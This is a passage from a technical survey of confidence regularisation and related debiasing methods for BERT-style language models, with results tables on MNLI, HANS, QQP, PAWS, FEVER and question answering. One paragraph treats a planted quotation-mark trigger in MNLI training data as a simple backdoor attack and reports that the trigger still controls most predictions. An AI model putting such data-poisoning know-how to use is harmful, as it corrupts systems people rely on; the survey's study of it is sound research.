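$$0.69 \times 93 + 0.31 \times 40 \approx 76.6$$

which is almost the same as for confidence regularisation. If it means a fall of 40 points from a high starting level, product of experts would come out ahead. Its errors would be more lopsided in either case, and that could matter in practice. A website that merges duplicate questions, for example, has little use for a model that misses half of them.

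More counterexamples may make special training unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP and trained BERT in the usual way. Its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP. The training and test pairs came from the same procedure, so some of that gain may be specific to PAWS. Confidence regularisation seems most useful when the training data has enough counterexamples to learn from but too few to overcome the shortcut by themselves.

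Anyone considering the method can check for this problem before training the teacher or the student, because the bias-only model gives β for every training example. If β is high on most of the data, as on QQP, ordinary accuracy is likely to fall. Examples that directly contradict the shortcut have to be counted separately, because other kinds of pair can also have a low β.

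## Training when the shortcut is unknown or there are several

Utama and colleagues could build bias-only models for their original experiments because earlier research had identified the shortcuts. A new dataset may have shortcuts that nobody has found yet, or several at once. Two papers from 2020 adapt confidence regularisation to these cases. In their follow-up paper, Utama and colleagues train a bias-only model without knowing the shortcut. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues combine several bias-only models for question answering in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*.

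### A bias-only model trained on very little data

The bias-only model in the follow-up paper is a second copy of BERT that trains on only 500 to 2,000 examples. If models learn shortcuts first, a copy whose training stops this early should have learned little else. This shallow model supplies β, and the teacher and student work as before.

Utama and colleagues based this on an experiment with an artificial shortcut. They trained BERT on several versions of the MNLI training set, in which the shortcut matched the correct label for between 60% and 90% of the pairs. The table shows BERT's accuracy after full training.

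| Training pairs where the clue is right | Original test pairs | Test pairs where the clue is right | Test pairs where the clue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1 | 90.9 | 78.5 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 92.8 | 75.5 |
| 80% | 83.7 | 95.3 | 70.4 |
| 90% | 83.6 | 97.1 | 61.7 |

The more often the clue was right, the more BERT relied on it, while accuracy on the original test pairs barely changed. Utama and colleagues also report that BERT learns easier examples faster, so a short training run should be enough to find the shortcut.

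They chose the number of examples and training passes by two criteria. The shallow model should correctly classify about 60% to 70% of the training examples it has not seen, because a much more accurate model would probably have started to learn the task itself. More than 90% of its predictions should also have a confidence above 0.9, because a less confident model would hardly flatten the targets. In the earlier example, a β of 0.5 lowered the target only to 0.76, while a β of 0.95 lowered it to 0.38.

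For MNLI, 2,000 examples and three passes met both criteria. QQP needed 500 examples and four passes, and FEVER needed 500 examples and five passes. The search used only training data, so it didn't need a challenge set.

A model that meets these criteria is badly calibrated by design. On MNLI, its average confidence is at least 84% and its accuracy is at most about 70%. It also produces many more flat targets than a hand-built model. If it is right on at least 60% of the examples and fewer than 10% of its predictions have a confidence below 0.9, then β is above 0.9 on at least half of the training set. The hand-built word-overlap model gave a β above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI.

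Such a small training sample could make the shallow model unreliable, so Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on different samples. Their accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 61% to 65%. They scored 79% to 85% on pairs that a simple overlap model gets right and 56% to 59% on the rest. On pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right, they scored 72% to 77%, compared with 48% to 50% on the rest. The shallow models therefore seem to pick up both known shortcuts. In one rare case, a run failed to learn anything and guessed at random, but such a failure is easy to notice and the run is easy to redo.

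### Annealing

Because the shallow model marks so many examples as shortcut-supporting, Utama and colleagues also tried to weaken its influence as training goes on. They call this annealing. At step $t$ of $T$, they replace the shallow model's probabilities $b_j$ with

$$\frac{b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_k b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - (1-a)\frac{t}{T}$$

This is the same kind of flattening that the method applies to the teacher, but here it makes the shallow model less certain. The exponent falls steadily from 1 to $a$, which is set to 0.8.

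At that setting, annealing changes confidence regularisation very little. Suppose the shallow model gives a probability of 0.95 to the correct label and 0.04 and 0.01 to the others. Over training, β falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the student's target for the correct label rises from 0.38 to 0.42.

Lowering $a$ makes the model rely more on the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues tested this on QQP with example reweighting, accuracy on PAWS fell as $a$ decreased. The balance was reasonable down to about 0.6, but at 0 the method had no advantage over ordinary BERT. Confidence regularisation would still flatten the targets mildly at $a = 0$, because β would end at 1/3 on every three-label example.

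### Results without knowing the shortcut

The table gives scores for confidence regularisation with each kind of bias-only model. Each score is the average of five runs on BERT-base, and the scores for the hand-built models come from the original paper.

| Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 |
| Hand-built | 84.5 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 |
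| Shallow | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 |
| Shallow, with annealing | 84.3 | 67.1 | 87.6 | 66.0 |

The shallow model keeps about four fifths of the hand-built model's gain on HANS and nearly all of it on FEVER-Symmetric. Its HANS score is 1.4 points lower, which is about the size of the spread between runs in the original experiment. It also raises in-distribution accuracy on FEVER by 2.3 points, although part of that may again come from a weak baseline.

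The score on MNLI drops by only 0.6 points, even though β is above 0.9 on at least half of the data. This weakens the earlier explanation for the drop of about 2 points on QQP, where a similar share of the targets was flat. A student can apparently learn MNLI quite well from targets that only slightly favour the right label, so the drop on QQP probably has other causes too.

The rival methods lose much more accuracy on MNLI with the shallow model. Product of experts fell to 80.7% and example reweighting to 81.4%, although both scored slightly higher than confidence regularisation on HANS (68.5% and 68.6%). Confidence regularisation's advantage on ordinary data is therefore larger when the shortcut is unknown. Annealing raised product of experts' accuracy by 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered it by 1.7 on HANS.

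For QQP and PAWS, the paper reports F1 scores instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the model's answers with that label that are right and the share of the label's true examples that the model finds. These scores are not directly comparable with the PAWS accuracies in the last section, but the two F1 scores together determine the overall accuracy. If $E$ is the share of wrong answers and $C$ the share of all pairs that are correctly classified duplicates, then the F1 score for duplicates is $2C/(2C+E)$. Solving for $C$, doing the same for non-duplicates and adding the two gives

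$$\frac{1-E}{E} = \frac{F_{\text{dup}}}{2(1-F_{\text{dup}})} + \frac{F_{\text{non}}}{2(1-F_{\text{non}})}$$

The last two columns of the table use this formula. They are approximate because the F1 scores are averages over several runs.

| Bias-only model | PAWS duplicates, F1 | PAWS non-duplicates, F1 | PAWS accuracy | QQP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 48.7 | 17.6 | 36.8 | 91.1 |
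| Hand-built | 49.0 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 89.0 |
| Shallow | 49.2 | 33.1 | 42.3 | 88.1 |
| Shallow, with annealing | 48.8 | 28.7 | 40.4 | 89.0 |

Students trained with the shallow model do as well on PAWS as those trained with the hand-built one, but lose about a point more on QQP. All of these students score well below the roughly 72% that always answering "non-duplicate" would get on PAWS. Example reweighting with the shallow model reaches about 61% on PAWS, but its QQP accuracy drops to about 83%.

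A comparison table in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) lists PAWS accuracies of 43.0% for the annealed version and 40.0% for the hand-built one. The F1 scores imply the opposite order, so this 3-point difference is poor evidence that the annealed version is better.

### What changed on HANS

The follow-up paper splits the HANS results by the correct answer, which shows how much of the shortcut remains. The table compares ordinary BERT with the student trained using the shallow model and no annealing. It also includes $d'$, which the last section used for PAWS to measure how well a model separates the two kinds of pair.

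| Type of pair | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | BERT, $d'$ | Student, entailed | Student, not entailed | Student, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96.0 | 51.8 | 1.80 | 81.8 | 78.2 | 1.69 |
| Subsequence | 99.5 | 7.4 | 1.13 | 93.7 | 31.7 | 1.05 |
| Constituent | 99.4 | 14.5 | 1.45 | 95.1 | 31.5 | 1.17 |

On subsequence pairs where the premise does not imply the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 7.4% to only 31.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the shortcut still determines most answers on these pairs. Results on the constituent pairs are similar. The student beats chance on both entailed and non-entailed pairs only in the lexical-overlap set, where its accuracy on the entailed pairs falls by 14 points.

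The values of $d'$ did not rise for any type of pair. As on PAWS, the student may answer "entailment" less often without getting better at telling when that answer is right. The small declines in $d'$ may mean nothing, because the measure again assumes bell-shaped scores and is imprecise when accuracy is close to 100%. But if the student had learned much about sentence structure, $d'$ should have risen.

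The gains also fall in different places than with the hand-built model, which improved subsequence pairs by 13.8 points and lexical-overlap pairs by only 0.9. With the shallow model, the gains are 9.3 and 6.1 points. One likely reason is that the hand-built model received a feature for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise. (The breakdown averages 68.7%, a point above the main HANS score of 67.7%, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

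### Results on other inference datasets

Training against one shortcut might make a model rely more on another. To check this, Utama and colleagues took students trained on MNLI and tested them on four other inference datasets, none of which targets a single shortcut. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary BERT and of each student.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Hand-built | Shallow | Shallow, with annealing |
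|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| RTE | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

The shallow model never made a student worse, and its average gain was 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the hand-built model. Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several shortcuts at once generalises better, but the evidence is thin. SICK accounts for most of the gain, the other changes are a point or less, and the table has no standard deviations.

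### Combining several bias-only models

Wu and colleagues worked on extractive question answering, in which a model finds the answer in a passage by choosing the answer's first and last tokens. The teacher therefore gives each token one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. They trained BERT-base on five datasets and built four bias-only models. The table shows the share of questions each bias-only model answers correctly on three of the datasets.

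| Bias-only model | Natural Questions | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the question word ("when", "where") | 47.5% | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| Gets no question at all | 38.5% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Gets only the passage sentence most similar to the question | 51.0% | 51.9% | 11.4% |
| Small, simple network | 38.7% | 32.7% | 17.4% |
| At least one of the four | 64.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% |
| All four | 23.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

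Wu and colleagues split the training data for each shortcut in half and used a model trained on one half to score the other, so that the models would not score examples they had memorised. β is the probability that a bias-only model gives to the correct token if that token is its top choice, and 0 otherwise.

They then combine the four values of β into one weight. Flattening every example that any of the models solves would affect most of the data, so they take the smallest value. They also scale each β down when its shortcut is common in the dataset:

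$$F = \min_k \left[\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{EM}_k}{\mathrm{EM}_{\text{teacher}}}\right)\beta_k\right]$$

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions that a model answers exactly right. The weight $F$ replaces β in the flattening formula. If any bias-only model fails on an example, that example has a weight of 0 and keeps the teacher's original probabilities.

This makes the flattening very mild. On Natural Questions, BERT's exact-match score was 63.7% and the sentence-similarity model solved 51.0%. If those are the figures in the formula, that model's scaling factor is about 0.20. The weight then cannot exceed 0.20, which corresponds to a temperature of at most 1.25. On QQP, where word overlap solves almost 80% of the examples and BERT about 91%, the same factor would be about 0.12. The scaling avoids flat targets, but it removes most of the flattening, especially where the shortcut is strongest.

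Mild flattening may be necessary in question answering because there are so many possible answers. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 152 tokens of an average Natural Questions passage. A β of 0.8 lowers the target to about 0.03, compared with 0.52 in the earlier three-label example, while a β of 0.18 lowers it to 0.82. Real teachers concentrate the remaining probability on a few tokens, so the actual effect is smaller, but the same β still lowers the target far more than it does with three labels.

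Wu and colleagues also tried a version that leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by $1-F$. They expected this to have the stronger effect because the weight acts directly on the loss. But like example reweighting, this version rewards the student for full confidence.

They tested each student on held-out data from its training set and on six datasets not used in training, including questions about biomedical articles, school textbooks and film plots. The table gives the change in exact match, in points, relative to ordinary BERT.

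| Training data | In-domain, weighted loss | In-domain, flattened teacher | Unfamiliar data, weighted loss | Unfamiliar data, flattened teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| HotpotQA | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| TriviaQA | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| SQuAD | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| NewsQA | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| All five together | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

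Neither version is clearly better. Both usually improve in-domain accuracy, whereas the original method at most preserved it on MNLI. The gains on unfamiliar data are largest for Natural Questions, where all four bias-only models succeed most often, and close to zero for NewsQA, where they rarely do. The paper reports no standard deviations, and the unfamiliar datasets have only about 700 to 2,900 questions each, so many of these differences could be due to chance. These datasets also measure general transfer, which can improve for reasons other than the model relying less on the shortcut.

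Without the scaling, confidence regularisation on Natural Questions with only the sentence-similarity model lowered in-domain accuracy by 5.3 points and raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by just 0.3. Using only the no-question model worked much better, lowering in-domain accuracy by 1.0 point and raising accuracy on unfamiliar data by 2.0. Much of the benefit of combining four models may therefore come from flattening fewer examples, and flattening them less.

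Distillation could also explain part of the gains. When Wu and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with the correct answers in the weighted-loss version, that version went from gaining 1.7 points on unfamiliar data to losing 0.2. They report no student trained by self-distillation alone, which would have shown how much the weights add. The NewsQA student is close to such a test, because all four models solve only 1% of its examples, and it gained almost nothing. So plain distillation does not seem to help on every dataset, but its effect on Natural Questions is unknown.

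### When an easy example is simply easy

Both papers treat a weak model's correct answer as a sign of a shortcut. But a weak model may also be right because an example is easy, and even where a shortcut exists, a stronger model may not use it.

In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested whether BERT-base relies on the same words as a weak model when both are right. BERT-base was trained in the ordinary way, like the teacher in confidence regularisation. They used two weak models, one that saw only the hypothesis or claim, and TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT. They removed one token at a time from each example, recorded how much the correct label's score changed, and compared BERT-base's results with the weak model's for that example. To decide how far apart the results had to be to count as different, they judged 1,000 examples by hand, and their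 measure agreed closely with these judgements.

On MNLI, BERT relied on clearly different words from the weak model in 32% of the easy examples, whichever weak model it was compared with. On FEVER, the share was about a third with the claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI pair, the weak model based its prediction of "contradiction" mostly on the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. The two models differed most often when the premise implied the hypothesis. For contradictions, BERT tended to use the same cues as the weak model.

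Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving these examples less weight wastes training data. They suggest reducing the penalty for labels where the models often differ, such as FEVER's label for claims that the evidence supports. Their objection also applies to confidence regularisation, since β does not depend on how the teacher reached its answer.

The strength of the objection depends on what BERT relied on instead of the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge that a model can ignore one shortcut and use another, so ignoring this one does not mean that BERT reasoned correctly. They also did not train a student that spares these examples, so they did not measure how much the supposed waste hurts performance. In the follow-up experiment by Utama and colleagues, using the shallow model lowered the MNLI score by a net 0.6 points, which leaves limited room for improvement on ordinary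 data. There could be more to gain on challenge sets.

Other evidence suggests that weak models do follow shortcuts. *Learning from others' mistakes* sorted 1,000 MNLI training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. In 43% of them, TinyBERT answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it answered "entailment" and the sentences shared many words. This only partly answers the objection, which concerns the weak model's correct answers. A model that makes mistakes through shortcuts can still get other examples right for good reasons. The shallow BERT models scored 56% to 59% on pairs that word overlap does not solve, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Some of that probably comes from other shortcuts, but some may be real understanding.

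Keeping the bias-only model weak also helps. Ghaddar and colleagues attach theirs to the third of BERT's twelve layers and train it together with the main model. The bias-only model learns less from examples on which the main model is still unsure. The main model's training downweights only examples that the bias-only model solves with a probability above 0.8. On MNLI, limiting what the bias-only model learns in this way reduced the share of downweighted examples from 23% to 18%. The bias-only model no longer solved, for example, a contradiction between "his knees were bothering him" and "He was in tip-top condition", which contains no obvious shortcut. Without this limit, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.5% on MNLI and from 71.2% to 64.6% on HANS. The method uses example reweighting, and Ghaddar and colleagues tuned it on the challenge sets, but the result suggests that a bias-only model can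 harm the main model's training if it is too strong.

*DBR* avoids part of the problem by masking individual shortcut words, so one word need not make a whole example less useful. For confidence regularisation, the objection could be tested directly by setting β to 0 on the examples where the teacher and the bias-only model rely on different words, then retraining the student. If the objection is right, accuracy should rise on ordinary data without falling on HANS.

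## Two other ways to score examples, and whether the scores matter

Two methods from 2021 keep the flattening formula but calculate the shortcut weight without a bias-only model. LTGR ("long-tailed distribution guided regularizer"), Du and colleagues' version of confidence regularisation, scores each example by the words that most influence the teacher. RMC ("robust model compression") scores each example by how much its loss changes as parts of the model are removed. Both papers also report results for students trained on targets softened without regard to the shortcut, which help show whether it matters which examples the method softens.

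### A score based on influential words

LTGR's score adds two signals. The first compares the teacher with the word statistics of the training data. For each word $w$ and label $y$, LTGR computes the local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor measures how often the word and the label occur together, and the second measures how much more likely the label is when the word is present. Suppose "never" makes up one in 1,000 words, 80% of its uses are in contradictions, and contradictions are a third of the data. Its LMI for "contradiction" is 0.0008 × log(0.80/0.33), or about 0.0007. A word that occurs once in a million words, always in a contradiction, scores only about 0.000001. LMI therefore favours common words, and the top 5% for each label are mostly function words, negations, punctuation and numbers.

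LTGR then uses integrated gradients to measure how much each word influences the teacher. This method moves from an all-zero input to the real one in 50 steps and adds up how strongly each word affects the probability of the correct label along the way. The first signal is 1 if either of the two most influential words is in the top 5%, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for 51.3% of MNLI training examples and 26.9% of FEVER training examples.

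The second signal relies on the finding that models learn shortcuts early. LTGR uses cosine similarity to compare the word influences after the first of six training passes with those at the end of training. The similarity is 1 when the two patterns have the same proportions. If the early and final versions of the model predict different labels, the signal is 0. LTGR adds the two signals and rescales the sum to between 0 and 1 to get the shortcut weight.

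If the rescaling halves the sum, an example with a shortcut word and a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95. Without the shortcut word, the weight is 0.45, which lowers the teacher's confidence from 0.95 to about 0.80 on a three-label example. An example that the teacher learned early and correctly, for good reasons, would also lose some of its signal.

Du and colleagues calculate the influence scores only for the classifier on top of BERT, which takes BERT's output vectors as input. Each vector already mixes information from the whole sentence pair, so a high score for "never" doesn't prove that the teacher used that word alone.

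LTGR's weight also differs from the original β in that it can be high when the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. In one MNLI example, the premise mentions increasing national saving to 19 and the hypothesis says that savings are 18 now. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment with a probability of 0.67, which the paper attributes to the number 18. A bias-only model that made the same mistake would give a low β and leave the teacher's wrong prediction almost unchanged, whereas LTGR can flatten it.

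### Keeping some of the correct label

LTGR's student learns from the correct labels as well as the flattened probabilities. Its loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,q) + \alpha\,H(s,q)$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct label, $s$ is the flattened output of the teacher and $q$ is the student's prediction. Du and colleagues set α to 0.8. This is the same as training on a single mixed target, $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha s$. The table shows the mixed target for the correct label when the teacher gives 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, as in the earlier examples.

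| Shortcut weight | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 (original method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With α at 0.8, even the flattest target clearly favours the correct label, at 0.47 compared with 0.27 for each of the others.

The mixture also helps when the teacher is wrong. In the earlier example, the correct label was neutral, but the teacher gave 0.80 to entailment and 0.15 to neutral. The original method gave the student a target of 0.78 for entailment. If LTGR's weight is 0.95, the target is 0.46 for neutral and 0.29 for entailment, so the student learns the right answer. If the weight is 0, entailment still leads by 0.64 to 0.32, so correcting the teacher requires both the label and a high weight.

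Accuracy on MNLI-hard rose with α but fell somewhat at 0.9, where the regularisation became too strong. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to targets close to one third for every label. That can't be the full explanation, because the original method uses no correct labels in its loss and still matched ordinary BERT on MNLI. LTGR probably flattens more of the data, though, since its first signal alone marks half of MNLI. Du and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.8 for α, and they report a comparison of values only on MNLI-hard, so LTGR's score on that set may be slightly optimistic.

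### Results for LTGR

The next table gives LTGR's results on BERT-base, averaged over three runs. "Easy first" is a rival method that trains on the examples in order, starting with those the bias-only model solves most confidently.

| Method | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 | 85.10 | 54.01 | 62.40 |
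| Example reweighting | 83.54 | 76.83 | 57.30 | 84.32 | 56.37 | 64.89 |
| Product of experts | 82.19 | 77.08 | 58.57 | 82.35 | 58.09 | 64.27 |
| Easy first | 81.03 | 76.97 | 56.39 | 81.20 | 55.36 | 64.29 |
| LTGR | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 | 85.46 | 57.88 | 65.03 |

As in the 2020 experiment, the softened targets preserved accuracy on ordinary data, while product of experts lost 2 to 3 points. The two methods scored about the same on the challenge sets. The gains were smaller on DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 40% fewer parameters, where LTGR raised accuracy on HANS from 53.83% to 55.88% and on MNLI-hard from 72.95% to 73.63%.

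All the HANS scores are low. LTGR's 58.03% is below the 61.1% that ordinary BERT reached in the 2020 experiment. Du and colleagues used a more complex classifier on top of BERT, which they think made the models rely more on shortcuts. They retrained the rival methods with the same classifier, so the comparison within the table is still fair.

The paper gives no standard deviations, which matters most for HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the classifier's initial weights. Accuracy on MNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs with lexical overlap and no entailment ranged from 5% to 55%. These pairs are one of six main categories in HANS, so if the categories are equally large, this range alone could move the overall score by about 8 points.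 An average over three runs varies much less, so LTGR's gain of 5.9 points is probably real, but gaps of one or two points between methods on HANS are weak evidence that one is better.

### The inserted quotation mark

Nobody knows exactly how much a model relies on natural shortcuts, so Du and colleagues added an artificial one. They put an unusual form of the double quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment pairs in MNLI's training set, or about 13,000. They chose this character because it is otherwise rare in MNLI. They then trained DistilBERT and tested it on MNLI-hard with the mark added to every hypothesis.

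| Test pairs | Ordinary training | LTGR |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, no marks | 81.96 | 82.10 |
| Entailment, marked | 100.0 | 98.63 |
| Contradiction, marked | 0.0 | 30.45 |
| Neutral, marked | 0.0 | 17.53 |

The ordinary model answered "entailment" every time it saw the mark. The LTGR model still got about 70% of the contradictions and 82% of the neutral pairs wrong, so the mark still determined most of its answers. If the three labels are equally common, the mark lowers accuracy from about 73% to 33% for the ordinary model and to 49% for the LTGR model, so LTGR recovers roughly two fifths of the loss.

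The softened targets should produce some improvement. With LTGR, a marked pair with a shortcut weight of 1 has a target of 0.47 for entailment and 0.27 for each other label. A student that used only the mark would learn log-odds of about 0.56 for entailment over either alternative, and strong evidence in the sentences can outweigh that. Almost no marked pairs in the training data have a label other than entailment, so there are few direct counterexamples to the mark, and the improvement has to come mostly from lower confidence.

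Du and colleagues also describe the test as a simple backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a hidden trigger controls the model. LTGR is too weak as a defence, because the trigger still works on most of the pairs an attacker would want to change. Du and colleagues did not run the rival methods on this test.

### A score based on pruned models

The second method comes from research on making models smaller. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT-base in two ways. They started from MiniLM, a six-layer model that another group had already distilled from BERT, and they separately used pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero.

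Compression reduced accuracy more on challenge data than on ordinary data. MiniLM scored 1.1 points lower than BERT-base on MNLI and 8.4 points lower on HANS, where its accuracy was 51.4%. Pruning 40% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on MNLI and 5.1 on HANS.

RMC uses the same kind of damage to score the training examples. It prunes BERT to five levels, removing between 20% and 85% of the weights, and records each example's loss $l_t$ at every level. The variance of the five losses is

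$$v = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}(l_t-\bar{l})^2$$

where $\bar{l}$ is their average. If even the most heavily pruned model solves an example, its loss stays low and the variance is small, so RMC treats the example as easy. Losses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 have a variance of about 0.001. Losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0 have a variance of about 0.5.

Du and colleagues checked the score by using it to divide MNLI's development set into easy and hard pairs. This division agreed with the hypothesis-only classifier's for 82.8% of the pairs. However, if every pruned model gets a pair confidently wrong, with losses of about 2.5 to 2.8, the variance is again only 0.01, so RMC would treat a pair on which the shortcut consistently fails as one that the shortcut solves. The model being trained then has to get the correct label from the unflattened part of the loss.

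RMC turns the variance into the exponent $d$ that flattens the teacher's probabilities, in place of $1-\beta$:

$$d = d_{\min} + (1-d_{\min})\,\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

The example with the highest variance has an exponent of 1, so it keeps the teacher's output. The one with the lowest variance has the exponent $d_{\min}$, a floor that prevents completely flat targets. The table shows the floor for each dataset and its effect on a teacher probability of 0.95. For the three-label datasets, the other two labels have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01.

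| Dataset | Floor on the exponent | Highest temperature | Lowest flattened value for the teacher's 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.61 |
| QQP (two labels) | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.64 |

Du and colleagues chose the floors by using the variance score to split the ordinary development data into easy and hard pairs, then comparing accuracy on the two groups. They did not use the challenge sets for this, which makes the results more trustworthy. As in LTGR, the student also learns from the correct labels, which have a weight of 0.1 in the loss. The main drawback is having to train five pruned models before the student.

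### Results for smaller students

In the RMC experiments, the teacher is an ordinary BERT-base, and the student is either MiniLM or a BERT with 40% of its weights pruned. The table includes accuracy on the MNLI development pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right ("easy") and on those it gets wrong ("hard"). All scores are averages of three runs.

| Student | MNLI | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | HANS |
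|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, ordinary training | 83.1 | 90.9 | 73.2 | 51.4 |
| MiniLM, RMC | 83.7 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 57.8 |
| Pruned BERT, ordinary training | 84.0 | 91.0 | 74.9 | 54.7 |
| Pruned BERT, RMC | 84.2 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 58.6 |

RMC lowers MiniLM's accuracy on the easy pairs by 0.3 points, or about 16 of 5,488 pairs, and raises it on the hard pairs by 1.7 points, or about 73 of 4,302. This trade-off is similar to the one estimated earlier for the original method against the hypothesis-only shortcut.

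On HANS, MiniLM gained 6.4 points but stayed below its teacher's 59.8%. RMC therefore recovered most of the robustness lost to compression, but did not make the small model more robust than an ordinary BERT. The results on FEVER-Symmetric were better, with the pruned student scoring 61.9% on version 1, compared with 58.9% for the teacher. On QQP, where the original method lost about 2 points, RMC raised MiniLM's accuracy from 89.9% to 90.5%, but accuracy on PAWS pairs from Quora rose only from 31.0% to 33.4%.

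Liu and colleagues tested the original form of confidence regularisation in a different kind of compression. Their method freezes the weights of a trained BERT and learns which ones to delete, so the training loss affects only which weights are removed. Training with softened targets mildly improved accuracy on the challenge sets over the full BERT. Product of experts and example reweighting improved it more but reduced ordinary accuracy more. These results, averaged over four runs, fit the trade-off found in 2020.

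The two groups got different results from pruning itself. In the RMC experiments, pruning always lowered the HANS score, but Liu and colleagues found that pruning with an ordinary loss could slightly raise accuracy on HANS and PAWS. When they added HANS training examples, networks with up to 70% of their weights removed got nearly 100% on HANS. A pruned network can therefore represent the distinctions in HANS, so a lack of capacity alone does not explain the poor results after ordinary pruning.

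Model size still seems to matter in other settings. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) planted a feature in network-traffic data that agreed with the correct class 90% of the time. Changing the feature to a wrong value lowered the F1 score of small students by about 19 points and that of their much larger teacher by 10. Small models trained without the teacher relied on the feature about as much as the students did, so the paper attributes the difference to size rather than distillation.

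In another of its experiments, the student never saw the planted feature, but the student's ECE was still about 0.9 points higher when the teacher had trained with a reliable shortcut than when it had trained without one. Overconfidence can therefore pass to a student through the soft targets without the shortcut that caused it. This result comes from traffic data, but it supports softening the teacher's output before a student copies it.

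Changing how the student is trained may also help. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, smaller students were on average 7.3 points less accurate than their teachers on data where shortcuts fail. Distilling in several steps, through models of intermediate size, reduced this gap to 5.9 points. Better training data reduced it to 5.4, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5. Nobody appears to have combined any of these methods with targets softened by a shortcut weight.

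### Shuffling the scores

If the scores matter, assigning them to the wrong examples should remove the benefit. Du and colleagues tested this by shuffling LTGR's shortcut weights among the training examples. This keeps the distribution of weights the same, but the weight that flattens each example is now unrelated to it. They also tested each of LTGR's two signals alone.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
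|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| LTGR, shuffled weights | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
| LTGR, influential words only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| LTGR, early learning only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| LTGR, both signals | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

On HANS, the shuffled weights still give 3.1 points of the 5.9-point gain. That is close to the 3.3 points that plain self-distillation added in the 2020 ablation, so the random flattening may have contributed nothing. A test of LTGR with plain distillation would have settled this, but none was run.

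The 2.75-point difference between real and shuffled weights on HANS is uncertain. If HANS scores vary between runs as much as they did in the 2020 experiment, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1 to 2 points.

The difference is clearer on MNLI-hard, where shuffling the weights lowers accuracy by 1.7 points compared with ordinary training, while the real weights raise it by 1.7. Overall MNLI accuracy hardly changes, so accuracy on the easy pairs must have moved the other way. If the hard pairs are the same 44% of the development set as in the RMC experiments, accuracy on the easy pairs was about 91.1% for ordinary BERT, 92.4% with shuffled weights and 90.1% with real ones. Softening the wrong examples seems to have made the student rely more on the hypothesis-only shortcut.

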